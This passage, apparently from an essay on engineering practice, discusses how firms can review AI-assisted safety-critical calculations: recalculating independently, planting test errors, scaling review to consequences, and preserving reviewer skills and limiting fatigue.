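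Saving time can't justify many extra errors in safety-critical work. In another of Lijo's examples, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. It saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with, and replacing a cracked bracket across a fleet would take far longer. But AI can be worth using even if it saves no time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 took longer but scored higher on patient-care tasks.

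### Which remedies are worth their cost?

**Recalculating before seeing the AI's answer** prevents the reviewer from anchoring on it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The engineer should take the inputs from the original sources, or the recalculation will repeat a wrong load. Even an independent calculation can contain the same error as the AI's. One Georgia Tech student solved the circuit problem first, got the same wrong answer as o1 and didn't know how to proceed.

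Recalculating everything would use up most of the time saved, so it makes sense only where an error could be dangerous.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers detect errors by planting some for them to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a trial design that a firm could copy, in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to find 36 errors inserted in an AI-written paper. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The firm should plant the errors in copies so that none ends up in a released document.

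Errors planted to test reviewers should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. A firm that plants only wrong numbers could therefore overestimate how well its reviewers, human or AI, would notice a missing hazard.

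**Scaling the review to the consequences** is the most efficient of these remedies. Suppose 40 of the 500 claims determine whether the design is safe, and 1% of claims are wrong. An ordinary review that detects half of the errors leaves an average of 0.2 errors among those 40 claims. If an engineer recalculates them and detects 95% of the errors, the average falls to 0.02. Recalculating 40 claims at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, so the version with linked sources would still take about 16 hours instead of 25. A person has to choose the 40 claims, because an AI that misinterprets the design could label a critical claim as routine.

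### Can reviewers keep their skills?

All these remedies depend on engineers who can still do the work themselves. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues distinguish dexterity, such as knowing a program's file formats, from judgement, such as knowing whether a result makes physical sense. They expect AI agents to take over the dexterity and want engineers to keep the judgement. But engineers develop part of their judgement through routine work, so a firm that delegates all its routine work to AI may eventually have nobody who can check the AI.

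There is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented it among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. It is not known whether the same happens to stress engineers. A firm could reduce the risk by having junior engineers do some calculations without AI and by rotating the independent recalculations among its staff. The GKN engineer who took the task one step at a time also learned how the tool behaved, so engineers can learn from supervising an agent if the firm gives them time.

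Fatigue is harder to solve, because most of the remedies add to the reviewer's work. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues point to software engineering, where agents have taken away the satisfaction of solving small problems and left people with the exhausting job of supervision. They also warn of a rebound effect, in which faster tools lead firms to design more complex products and development takes as long as before. A firm that uses the time AI saves to produce more documents could exhaust its reviewers in a similar way. Firms should limit how much each person reviews in a day, measure how well reviewers catch errors late in a shift as well as early, and let them withhold a signature when they haven't had enough time.
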